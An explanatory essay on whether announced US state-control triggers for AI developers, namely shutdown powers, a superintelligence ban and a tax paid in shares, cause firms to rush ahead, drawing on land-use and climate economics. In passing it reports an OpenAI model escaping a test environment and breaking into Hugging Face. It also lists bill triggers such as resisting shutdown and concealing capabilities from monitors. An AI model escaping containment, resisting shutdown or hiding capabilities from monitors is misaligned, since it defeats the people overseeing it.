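# Do announced state-control triggers make AI developers race to entrench themselves first?

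## State-control triggers and the time before they apply

A state-control trigger is a legal condition that, once met, allows or requires a government to restrict, approve, shut down, run or part-own a company's business. The condition can be a date, a level of revenue or computing power, or an accident. In 2025 and 2026, members of the United States Congress introduced several bills that would attach such triggers to AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train large AI models and sell access to them. None of the bills has become law, but developers can read them, and a company that expects to lose some of its freedom on a known date has a reason to use that freedom beforehand, by training its next model sooner or signing customers to longer contracts. It is still an open question whether announced triggers have this effect on AI developers, and whether one company's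 rush leads its rivals to rush too.

### What a trigger lets the state do

Restriction ranges from slowing a service down to switching it off. The company stays in private hands but loses the use of a product, perhaps only for a week. Prior approval keeps a product off the market until an official approves it, as with a new medicine. Ownership gives the state shares in the company, along with votes and part of the profits.

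Developers would have different reasons to hurry in each case. If approval applies only to new products, a model that reaches customers before the rule starts may never need it. If officials can order a shutdown, a developer gains from having customers whom a shutdown would hurt, because officials will then hesitate to order one. If the state takes half of the shares, it takes the same fraction however fast the company has moved, so speed alone doesn't protect the owners. The moves worth making early are then mostly financial, such as buying back shares or moving the head office abroad.

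### Five dates, and what firms know at each

A law of this kind has at least five dates: the first serious proposal, the introduction of a bill, enactment, the date its duties take effect, and the first enforcement. The announcement period runs from the day a rule becomes expected to the day the government enforces it. Firms can act at any point in this period, though what they know changes considerably during it.

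AI developers know only a bill's direction until its text is released. On 1 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, described on the Senate floor his plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. He released the text on 18 June, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Similarly, the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced on 3 September "forthcoming legislation" to ban superintelligence, AI that outdoes humans in every area. The bill was introduced on 23 September.

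Once a bill is public, developers can see its terms, but it usually has little chance of passing, so cheap precautions make more sense than expensive ones. Bringing a release forward by a month costs less than building a data centre in response to a bill that may die in committee. If the bill is enacted, developers face a deadline. Sanders's ownership bill leaves 90 days between enactment and the tax, which is too short to build much but long enough to release a finished model or close a sale. After the effective date, an agency often still needs time to hire staff and write its rules, and a firm may carry on as before in the hope that nobody is ready to check. The superintelligence ban closes that gap by freezing advanced development before the rules are written.

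A date trigger applies from a fixed day, whatever the firm has done. An example would be a halt to all large data-centre construction from the day the president signs a bill. A threshold trigger applies when a firm or model passes a stated level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), capability, revenue or users. For example, a developer might need a licence once its AI revenue reaches $500 million a year.

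Lawmakers must also decide whether to grandfather things that already exist, which means exempting them or treating them more gently. The European Union's AI Act gave general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 does the opposite. According to the summary in congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it bans continuing construction as well as starting it, so a half-built site has no advantage over one where work hasn't begun. A law can also set a look-back date, which is a cut-off earlier than the day the law passes. If a law passed in June exempts only the data centres begun before January, a company that breaks ground in May gains nothing by starting before the law passes.

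### The bills before Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill with the broadest political base. They introduced the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill has a standing duty and an emergency power. Under the standing duty, a developer must keep the technical means to stop its model running, cut off users and shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has 90 days from enactment to issue the rule. The emergency power lets the Secretary order any of those steps once a "covered incident" has occurred. Incidents include:

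- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

A developer may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stands in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

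A company is covered only if its system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to outsiders, so on this wording a model that a developer keeps for its own use appears not to be covered. The Secretary would revise the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so it is risky to plan around the exact figures. Models already on sale are not exempt.

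That leaves a developer little formal advantage in rushing. The emergency power has no set date that a developer could act before, and haste could well make an incident more likely. The one softer advantage is that the Secretary, who must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rule, might treat a model more gently if power companies or hospitals already depend on it. In August, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) reported Lieu's call for passage before the end of the year. No vote seems to have followed by December.

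The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes much further. It combines a permanent prohibition, a temporary pause and, after the pause, prior approval. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the pause would begin at once for systems trained on 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The leading developers' models passed 10^25 operations some years ago, so for those companies the trigger is in effect the date of enactment, not the compute threshold.

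The incentive is less clear for existing models. The pause applies to development, so a model already on sale at enactment looks better placed than one still in training. Its seller could presumably keep earning from it while the department was being set up, but would need a charter later. This is the clearest reward for haste in any of the bills, and it would grow the longer the department took to get ready. But the bill also prohibits superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and the agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders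 floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A developer that rushed a very capable model to market might therefore find it prohibited. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, lists the bills as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, both in committee after the November elections.

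The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would give the government ownership through a tax paid in shares. A company with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and use them to place directors on the company's board, so the stake would carry real control as well as income. Sanders's office valued the whole fund at $7 trillion.

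The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers that go into them, or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a figure the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods became more efficient. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies that already qualify 90 days after enactment, which makes it a date trigger for them. It would apply to companies that grow into it later within 90 days of qualifying, which is a threshold trigger. Companies that also run other kinds of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

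The bill was drafted with early movers in mind. Its test applies to any tax year that begins after 31 December 2025, almost six months before the text came out, so a company that passed $200 million in 2026 could not easily escape by reorganising before enactment. Share buybacks do not reduce what the company owes. If it later issues new shares, it owes the fund a matching number, even when the new shares go to staff exercising options granted long ago. Another rule covers companies that move abroad but keep their American management or most of their shareholders. The tax falls on the company, so the age of its models makes no difference. The bill does not appear to have moved past introduction.

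An older bill refers to nationalization more directly than any of these. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, a form of prior approval. In the text on congress.wiki, the testing programme must also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy must send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework. That passage does not transfer any company to the state, and Congress would have to pass another law to do so. The provision does give developers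 an early warning and a rough timetable. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the tracker LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no floor debate.

### Control without a trigger

A government can also gain control of an industry gradually, without taking ownership of it. Writers on AI policy call this soft nationalization. The state might begin by requiring reports and placing resident inspectors, then require approval for large training runs or certain customers, and later ask for board seats. Those who expect this argue that an outright takeover would cause legal and financial upheaval, since the main AI laboratories either belong to some of the largest companies in the world or depend on them, and that officials can get most of what they want for national security from smaller measures. This is a forecast, and the ownership bill shows that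 at least some legislators would rather take ownership at once. If the forecast is right, developers face a series of small losses of freedom with no single deadline.

One such loss came without any new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after officials judged their safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the government had to improvise with a trade tool that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and shutdown. He is using the episode to argue for his own bill, so he has an interest in describing it this way. But the episode is relevant to how developers should see a trigger law, because without one they still face some chance of state control, on terms they cannot predict. A law with clear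 conditions could leave them less anxious.

### After the midterm elections

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the ownership bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In September the Associated Press gave the superintelligence ban little chance for the same reason, in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Republican control ends in January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next morning, with several races still undecided, Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* counted at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats for the Democrats.

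President Trump can still veto bills. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reported that he immediately stressed this power, while adding that he was open to good ideas from the other side. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats do not have. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Every bill described above lapses when the new Congress convenes, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, possibly with different dates and thresholds.

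The Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-author and a modest aim, and it seems the most likely of the three 2026 bills on developers to pass under divided government. The ban and the half-share probably need a different president, and so would pass in 2029 at the earliest. They can get hearings and perhaps a House vote well before then, and candidates for 2028 are already publishing AI plans. For the most severe triggers, the election may have done more to lengthen the time between announcement and enactment than to bring enactment closer. Developers could train several generations of models during two or more years of credible threat.

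### The extra speed

AI developers were racing before anyone proposed these laws, and Sanders's own case for the ban rests on that. So if developers build quickly while a bill is pending, that doesn't show that the bill sped them up. The relevant effect is anticipatory acceleration, which is activity that a firm moves forward or adds because it expects a rule to restrict that activity later. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten months, hears that a pause is likely to start in eight, and releases in seven. The trigger has caused three months of acceleration. If a rival's progress would have forced the release in seven months anyway, the trigger has caused none, but an outside observer would see the same thing in both cases.

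Doing planned work earlier also differs from doing extra work. When a developer brings a release forward, a lull follows, and its total activity over two years may hardly change. But a developer that builds a data centre it would not otherwise have built adds capacity permanently and takes on debt, which puts it under pressure to use that capacity.

The dates of the bills can also mislead. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, but the announcement cannot have caused the release, which would have taken far longer than a day to prepare. Legislators tend to write such bills when AI is advancing fast or has just frightened people, as the Hugging Face break-in did in July. Fast progress then produces both the bill and the spending that follows it, and anyone who compares the months before a bill with the months after will credit the bill with a speedup that would have happened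 anyway. A fair test needs to compare firms or projects that the rule would cover with some that it would not.

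## When a firm gains by moving before the trigger

Whether a developer gains by hurrying depends on how much of a project's value hurrying would save and how much it would cost. The model below calculates this for one firm deciding alone. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published source.

Suppose a developer has a large project under way, such as a new model and the contracts to sell it. V is what the project would earn over its life if no trigger law ever applied, and q is the developer's estimate of the chance that the law will bind. If the law binds and the project finishes after the trigger, the developer keeps only a share k of V, because officials hold the product back, limit its use or take part of the profit. If the law binds but the project finishes before the trigger, the developer keeps a share s, which is larger than k because of grandfathering.

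A developer that keeps to its schedule should expect to lose q(1 − k)V, which is the chance that the law binds multiplied by the value it would then lose. A developer that hurries should expect to lose q′(1 − s)V instead, where q′ is the chance that the law binds once the developer has sped up. It also pays C, the cost of speeding up, which includes overtime, higher prices for early delivery of chips and discounts for customers who sign now. The gain from haste is therefore:

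V[q(1 − k) − q′(1 − s)] − C

If speeding up doesn't change the chance that the law binds, q′ equals q and the formula reduces to q(s − k)V − C. C covers only the developer's own costs, so it excludes any harm a rushed model does to other people unless the developer has to compensate them.

### Four cases

Suppose V is $100 billion, q is 0.2 and k is 0.5. A developer that keeps to its schedule then expects to lose $10 billion. The table shows how it would do if it hurried, for different values of s and q′.

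| Case | s | q′ | Expected loss after hurrying | Gain before C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early projects are mostly exempt | 0.9 | 0.2 | $2bn | $8bn |
| No grandfathering | 0.5 | 0.2 | $10bn | $0 |
| No grandfathering, and size halves the chance that the law binds | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5bn | $5bn |
| No grandfathering, and haste provokes the law | 0.5 | 0.3 | $15bn | −$5bn |

The first two cases differ only in grandfathering. With grandfathering, the developer would pay up to $8 billion to finish before the trigger. Without it, the developer gains nothing by hurrying, however likely or severe the law is, because s − k is zero. Sanders's half-share tax is close to the second case, because s and k are both about 0.5.

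In the third case the developer gets no formal exemption, but it grows so quickly that officials become reluctant to act. *Takings, Compensation, and Equal Treatment for Owners of Developed and Undeveloped Property* (Innes, 1997) models a similar problem with land. A government that takes private land for public use wastes less if it takes empty plots before plots with buildings, so owners who expect no compensation build early to make their land less likely to be taken. Innes found that the government can remove this incentive by paying compensation, or by treating owners of developed and undeveloped land equally.

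Sparing the developed land is sensible once the buildings are up. It does harm only because owners expect it and build early. Officials who spare a widely used AI model would face the same problem. Equal treatment may not always be best, however. *Land Development Restrictions and Preemptive Action* (Lange and Liu, 2014) also models owners who build early to avoid regulation, and finds that the best policy generally has to treat owners differently.

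In the fourth case, a firm can lose by moving early. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is easy to imagine a rushed release going wrong and bringing a law closer. A developer that expects this should slow down, even if it gains nothing else by doing so.

But grandfathering weakens that deterrent. If s is 0.9, a rise in the chance of the law from 0.2 to 0.3 costs the developer only $1 billion more, and the gain from haste is still $7 billion. Even if its haste made the law certain, the developer would break even before counting C. So a developer that trusts its exemption has little reason to fear provoking the law, and its rivals would bear part of the damage.

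### What an announcement changes

Before anyone proposes a trigger law, q is small, and so is the gain from speeding up. Suppose early projects are mostly exempt (s is 0.9) and speeding up costs $3 billion. If the developer puts the chance of a law at 2%, speeding up saves an expected $0.8 billion and isn't worth the cost. If a serious bill raises that chance to 20%, the expected saving is $8 billion, and the developer should speed up. It breaks even at 7.5%. A bill that is very likely to fail can therefore still change behaviour if the project is valuable enough relative to the cost of speeding up.

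The announcement's effect depends on how far it moves q. Some developers may already have thought state control likely, and the June 2026 directive against Anthropic gave them reason to. Another bill moves q less for them.

An announcement can also change s and k, because the text of a bill shows who would be exempt. Developers that hear only rumours of a licensing law may assume that models already on sale will be exempt, and hurry to release their own. If the text then has no exemption, s falls to k and the reason to hurry disappears, even though the law has become more likely.

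Turnbull (2002), in *Land Development under the Threat of Taking*, modelled land developers facing a possible regulatory taking, a rule that removes much of a property's value but leaves the owner in possession. In the model, the threat speeds up planned building, while a regulation that is certain to be imposed affects both the timing and the density of building differently. This is a reason to study how AI developers act during the announcement period separately from how they act in the years after a law applies.

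### Dates and thresholds

When the trigger is a fixed date, a firm gains by hurrying only if that gets the project finished in time. Suppose a pause on new models starts in eight months, and a developer can save at most three months by working faster. Only models due between eight and eleven months from now are worth rushing, because earlier ones will be out before the pause anyway and later ones will miss the date even if rushed. If firms respond this way, releases should cluster shortly before the date, with a gap after it.

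This assumes the developer knows the date. The pause in Sanders's superintelligence ban would start on enactment, which nobody can predict. Suppose the chance of enactment is 2% in each month the bill is still pending. A model due in ten months then has about an 18% chance of being too late, close to the 20% in the cases above. Bringing it forward to month seven helps only if enactment falls within the three months saved, which has about a 5% chance of happening. With s at 0.9 and k at 0.5, finishing early is then worth about $2 billion before costs, compared with $8 billion when the date is known. An unpredictable date gives developers less reason to rush any particular project, but that reason applies to every project for as long as the bill could still be enacted.

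With a threshold trigger, the developer's own progress determines when the law applies. A company can finish a model before a fixed date such as 1 January, but faster work on capability only brings a capability threshold nearer. So q′ is higher than q, as in the fourth case above, and the developer may do better by staying below the threshold.

With the same figures, a developer that builds the full model expects to keep $90 billion of its $100 billion, after allowing for a 20% chance of losing half. A weaker model that the law could never reach is better if it would earn more than $90 billion. So while the law is only a possibility, the developer will give up at most a tenth of the project's value to avoid it. Once the law is in force and q is 1, the full model is worth only $50 billion, and the developer would give up as much as half. The developer is therefore likely to hold back slightly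 during the announcement period and more afterwards, whereas the rush before a date trigger ends when the date arrives.

A developer can stay below a threshold and still grow in ways the threshold doesn't measure. If the test is annual revenue, it can give its product away to gain users, or sign long contracts that defer most of the payments. If the test is training compute, it can sign up customers for its existing model and build data centres that it will use for larger models once it decides to cross the threshold. If the test is capability, it might also put off the evaluations that would show how capable its model is. The developer could then score low on the law's test while becoming much harder to restrict, which would lower q′ by the route in the third case.

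The largest developers have already passed the compute thresholds in the ownership bill and the superintelligence ban, so holding back does not help them under either. Thresholds matter more to smaller companies, and to all developers when the threshold is a level of capability that no model has reached yet.

A law that combines a date with a threshold can make developers rush to cross the threshold. Suppose that from 1 January every model above a certain size will need a licence, except those already on sale. A developer that was planning a smaller model for the autumn now has a reason to build a bigger one, because autumn is its last chance to release one without a licence.

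### When waiting is worth more

The formula assumes the developer makes a final choice between two schedules. In practice the developer can also wait to see what happens, and according to investment theory, it has good reason to do so when the money can't be recovered. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains this with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386. Waiting gives up a year's sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

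The difference of $86 is the value of keeping the choice open. This value can be large in more realistic settings. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in simulations that a firm should often wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is the standard textbook on the subject.

A trigger law creates this kind of uncertainty, so it could make developers delay building a data centre until they know the terms. But grandfathering can reverse the result. Suppose that in the widget example, the fall to $50 is the effect of a new law that applies only to factories built after this year, while older ones go on earning $100. Building now then yields an expected profit of $550, while waiting still yields $386. The firm should therefore build now, even though the uncertainty is the same as before.

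Pindyck notes that waiting loses its value when an opportunity is about to disappear, such as when a mineral lease is close to expiring or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. An exemption for early projects is much like an expiring lease. A low cost also favours moving early. In Pindyck's example, a factory that costs less than $642 is worth building immediately, because the firm has less to lose if the price falls. By the same reasoning, a developer has more reason to release a nearly finished model early than to start a new data centre early.

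Uncertainty about a law's content can also make firms wait and then act in a burst. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, modelled a firm that knows a tax reform is coming but doesn't know the new rate. The firm always stops investing for a time before the reform, saves up its projects, and then carries out many of them together once it knows the rate. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together. If the reform is far off, the firm invests normally at first.

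Two features of Stokey's model limit how far it applies to AI. First, the new tax falls on all of the firm's capital, whenever the firm installed it, so investing early earns no exemption (the case where s equals k) and nothing offsets the benefit of waiting. Second, the firm's projects are largely closed to rivals. If others could take the same opportunity, they would compete to be first, and nobody would wait. A developer that controls a site with a power supply can probably leave it empty for a year. It has much less time to win a large customer that its rivals are also pursuing.

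The effect of uncertainty on investment also depends on whether changes are gradual or sudden. Prices move a little all the time, whereas tax rates often stay the same for years and then jump. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, found that uncertainty from continual small changes slows investment, while uncertainty about sudden tax changes speeds it up. A trigger law makes a sudden change, so the general finding that uncertainty delays investment doesn't settle whether AI developers will wait. They are most likely to wait if they will learn the terms soon and early projects will get no special treatment.

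### The green paradox

The best-known general argument that an announced rule can backfire comes from climate economics. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that a carbon tax can speed up global warming if fossil fuel owners expect the tax to rise quickly. He called this the green paradox.

The argument starts from an oil owner's choice between selling a barrel now and leaving it in the ground. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract, a barrel sells for $100 today, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who expects a price of $105 next year doesn't mind which year he sells in, because $100 in the bank will also grow to $105. Now the government announces a tax of $20 a barrel, starting next year. Waiting would leave him with $85, so he sells today. Other owners do the same. The extra supply pushes today's price down until selling now is no better than waiting, and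 people burn more oil before the tax starts.

A tax of 20% in both years would have no such effect. The owner would keep $80 today, which would grow to $84 in the bank, and he would also keep $84 if he sold next year. He would be poorer but would have no reason to hurry, just as a developer has none when s equals k. The owner's timing depends on how the tax changes over time. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, extends this rule to any policy that lowers the price producers receive, including subsidies for solar power. Owners sell sooner if the expected loss per barrel grows faster than the rate of interest, later if it grows more slowly, and at the same time as before if it grows at the same rate.

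Some of the assumptions behind this fit AI developers well. The owners act on policies that don't yet exist, and large developers plausibly do the same. They care about when a burden arrives as well as how heavy it is, which is the central idea in the formula above.

Oil's fixed stock is a poor match for AI models. A barrel sold today can't be sold again next year, so the owner always has some reason to hold it back, and the expected tax weakens that reason. A developer has no such reason to hold back a model, because it can keep selling access to the same one. Developers are slowed by the large amounts of time and money that development takes. Oil is cheap to extract by comparison: Sinn puts average production costs in 2006 at about 15% of the selling price. An oil owner can therefore respond to an announcement by pumping faster, while a developer may have to spend billions of dollars first.

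The general result doesn't require a fixed stock, however. In *Announcing Climate Policy*, Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2010) assumed that fuel is plentiful and still found that announcing a carbon tax raises emissions before the tax begins. In their model, households know that the tax will reduce economic output, so they save more beforehand to protect their later consumption. Their savings pay for extra machinery, which uses energy. The result also holds when nobody knows the starting date. The mechanism depends on saving across a whole economy, so it can't be applied directly to a single AI company. But a developer might still build extra computing capacity before a limit on construction if it expected to be allowed to use that capacity afterwards.

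Most of the AI bills would also work more through limits and permits than through taxes. *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity* (Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf, 2008) is a closer comparison because it models a cap on emissions. In the model, emissions rise as soon as the government announces the cap, if there is a delay before the cap applies. But this model, too, assumes a limited supply of fuels.

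A more important difference is that next year's tax can't apply to money an owner has already banked from selling his oil, so s is 1 in the formula. A model, however, keeps earning after its release, so a later law can still apply to most of its income unless the law exempts that income. The parallel with oil is closest for income that a developer can collect before the trigger, and weakest for assets that take many years to pay for themselves.

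For long-lived assets, an announcement can reduce activity. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) summarises simulations of energy markets in which investors begin to abandon coal power about ten years before a carbon price starts, because a new plant would have too few profitable years. This cuts emissions by 5 to 20% before the policy applies. Oil producers pump somewhat more, as the green paradox predicts, but the fall in coal use outweighs this in almost every case, except when the carbon price is very low and starts very late, for example after 2050.

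The same thing could happen to a data centre. Suppose the $100 billion project would cost $92 billion to build, for a profit of $8 billion without any law. A 20% chance of losing half its value reduces the expected income to $90 billion, so the developer should cancel it. If finishing early would preserve 90% of the value, the expected income is $98 billion, and the project is worth rushing as long as the rush costs less than $6 billion. The same announced law can lead to a cancellation or a rush, depending on the exemption.

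Not all tests of the theory on fossil-fuel companies support it. For instance, Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) found in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019.

The coal result also depends on investors believing that the government will do what it has announced. Sinn doubts that governments can make such promises credible, because later policymakers can change the plan and will face pressure to tighten it as the climate warms. He adds that an owner's fear of a tighter plan works much like the fear of expropriation, though in other industries that fear can also slow investment. AI developers have similar reason for doubt, because a later Congress could withdraw any exemption that this one grants. A developer that doesn't expect its exemption to last gains less from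 finishing a model early and more from being paid early, for example by offering customers a discount for paying several years in advance.

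## What firms did before other announced rules

State-control triggers for AI are too recent for there to be much evidence of their effects. But governments have announced costly rules in other industries for decades, and economists have measured what landowners, truck buyers and power companies did before those rules applied to them. The most useful studies compare people a rule was likely to affect with similar people it was unlikely to affect. None of these rules gave the state shares in a business, so the cases are better evidence about when acting early is worthwhile than about how far an AI developer would go to entrench itself.

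### Timber and the red-cockaded woodpecker

Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, damaging an endangered animal's habitat counts as harming the animal, which is illegal even on private land. But the restriction applies only where the animal lives, so an owner is free to clear suitable land that the animal hasn't yet reached. The animal's arrival triggers the restriction, and the owner can often prevent that arrival by clearing the land first.

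The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southeastern United States. As Lueck and Michael (2003) explain in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. The birds prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old but will use trees of 40 to 70 years if they find nothing older, so an owner who cuts the pines early can usually keep the birds away.

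Lueck and Michael tested whether owners in North Carolina did this. They used a government survey of 1,199 privately owned plots of pine and mixed forest, carried out in 1984–85 and repeated in 1989–90. Owners had harvested 385 of the plots by the second survey. To measure how likely birds were to move into each plot, Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles. They then compared plots near many colonies with plots near few, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees.

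Owners near woodpecker colonies cut their trees more often and at a younger age. The chance that an owner harvested a 50-year-old stand was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles, and 50.9% with 171, the average for the region where the birds are most common. Having many colonies nearby rather than few lowered the age at harvest by 2.5 to 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut about three years early, and think it more likely that most changed nothing while a few cut much earlier. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a landowner famous for his dispute with the government, began cutting at 40 years instead of 80.

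In the formula for the gain from haste, s is close to 1 here because woodpeckers don't settle on cleared land, so the rule never applies to it. C is also low, because an owner who cares only about timber should cut these pines at 30 to 35 years anyway. Many owners of older trees were keeping them for hunting or scenery, and would earn more from timber by cutting them.

Owners couldn't know when birds would arrive and trigger the rule, or whether they ever would. The rise of seven percentage points roughly fits the weak but steady pressure that this uncertainty creates, though it may seem small given that acting early cost owners little and protected them fully.

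The study has some weaknesses. The effect is statistically reliable at 10 and 15 miles but not at 5, where it should be strongest. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots already had birds on them, so their owners couldn't legally cut. Most of the plots with many colonies nearby are also in one region, the Sandhills, so anything else unusual about forestry there could explain part of the difference.

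A second study of the same bird, by the forest economist Daowei Zhang, found that owners were 25% more likely to cut if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile, according to *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2008) by Adler, a law professor and critic of the Act. Zhang reached a similar result with different data, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one survey.

### The weaker response of the 1990s

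Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft working paper, repeated the test with later data from a survey of 530 North Carolina owners covering 1993 to 1997. A simple regression still showed earlier cutting near woodpeckers, but a method better suited to the data, which accounts for stands not yet cut, showed no clear effect in either direction. In one version, going from few woodpecker colonies to many lowered the harvest age by about 0.7 years, compared with 2 years in a similar calculation for the 1980s.

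Lueck and Michael offer two explanations. The first is that the newer survey recorded less about the trees and their value, so the analysis may have missed something important. The second is that the government had made the rule milder. In 1992 officials drafted guidelines that halved the amount of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony. In 1995 they began the Safe Harbor programme in the Sandhills, in which an owner agrees to protect a base population of birds and the government promises no further restrictions if more arrive. Milder rules raise k in the formula, which reduces the gain from cutting early.

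A third possible explanation is that the survey of the 1990s covered only "non-industrial" owners, meaning those who don't run sawmills or other wood-using plants. Michael's earlier conference paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), found that industrial owners responded to the risk of woodpeckers and non-industrial owners did not. If that is right, the later survey would have found little early cutting even if the rules had stayed strict. The survey of the 1980s included both groups, with industrial firms owning 29% of the plots.

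If milder rules ended the early cutting, milder terms in a trigger law can prevent a rush by AI developers. If only commercial owners ever responded, the calm of the 1990s is no reason to expect the same from AI developers, because they are commercial firms with staff who follow legislation closely.

One detail in the later survey favours the first explanation. Some owners raked up fallen pine needles to sell to gardeners as mulch. They could keep doing this with woodpeckers in their trees, so they had less to lose from the restriction. These owners didn't cut early near colonies, and may even have let their trees grow longer. So at least some non-industrial owners seem to have considered how much the rule would cost them.

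Unlike private landowners, managers of national forests don't keep the money from timber sales, so they have little reason to cut before a restriction arrives. In the Pacific Northwest, timber harvests on federal land began to fall around 1988, when environmental groups started winning court orders to protect the northern spotted owl. Harvests on private industrial land were about the same after 1989 as in the decade before. Lueck and Michael add that private harvests seem to have risen between 1982 and 1988, perhaps because firms expected strict owl rules, but they warn that the figures are too coarse to separate the effect of owl protection from that of timber prices.

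### Land rushes after an official announcement

The woodpecker had been on the endangered list since 1970, so the studies above measure how owners responded to a threat they had known about for years. Other studies look at what happens just after an announcement, which is closer to an AI developer's situation when a bill appears.

List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied land suitable for an endangered species. They found that development accelerated right after each of several events likely to alarm owners. By their preferred estimate, owners developed their land about a year earlier overall. According to Adler, the species was the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl, near Tucson, Arizona, and officials published a map of its proposed habitat months before any restrictions applied. Owners therefore knew which land was at risk and had time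 to act.

A general building boom is unlikely to explain the result, because development in the owl's habitat rose just after each of several official announcements. Land prices also support the result. List and colleagues found that parcels in the habitat lost value when the map came out, so buyers evidently took the threat seriously. The one-year estimate still depends on the assumption that land inside and outside the habitat would otherwise have developed at a similar pace.

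In 2006, officials released a map of woodpecker sites around Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, and said they would look for more. Adler reports that the town issued 368 logging permits in the next eight months but few building permits. If owners had just been clearing land to build on, building permits should have risen too. The mayor told local papers that people were "just afraid a bird might fly in and make a nest".

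A similar rush had occurred in North Carolina in 1999, when state regulators proposed tighter rules on draining wetlands. Landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

In Texas, landowners near Austin cleared juniper trees after the federal government announced that it would protect the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird that nests among them. Owners could also have their land surveyed and, if it was unsuitable for the bird, get a government letter saying so. Lueck and Michael cite an estimate that such a letter raised a parcel's value by as much as 25%, which is a rough measure of how much owners valued being outside the rule.

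These episodes are larger than the average effects in the statistical studies, partly because reporters write about rushes and not about the towns where nothing happened. They can't show how often an announcement causes a rush, but they show how fast owners can act when an announcement identifies their property and the work takes only a few days.

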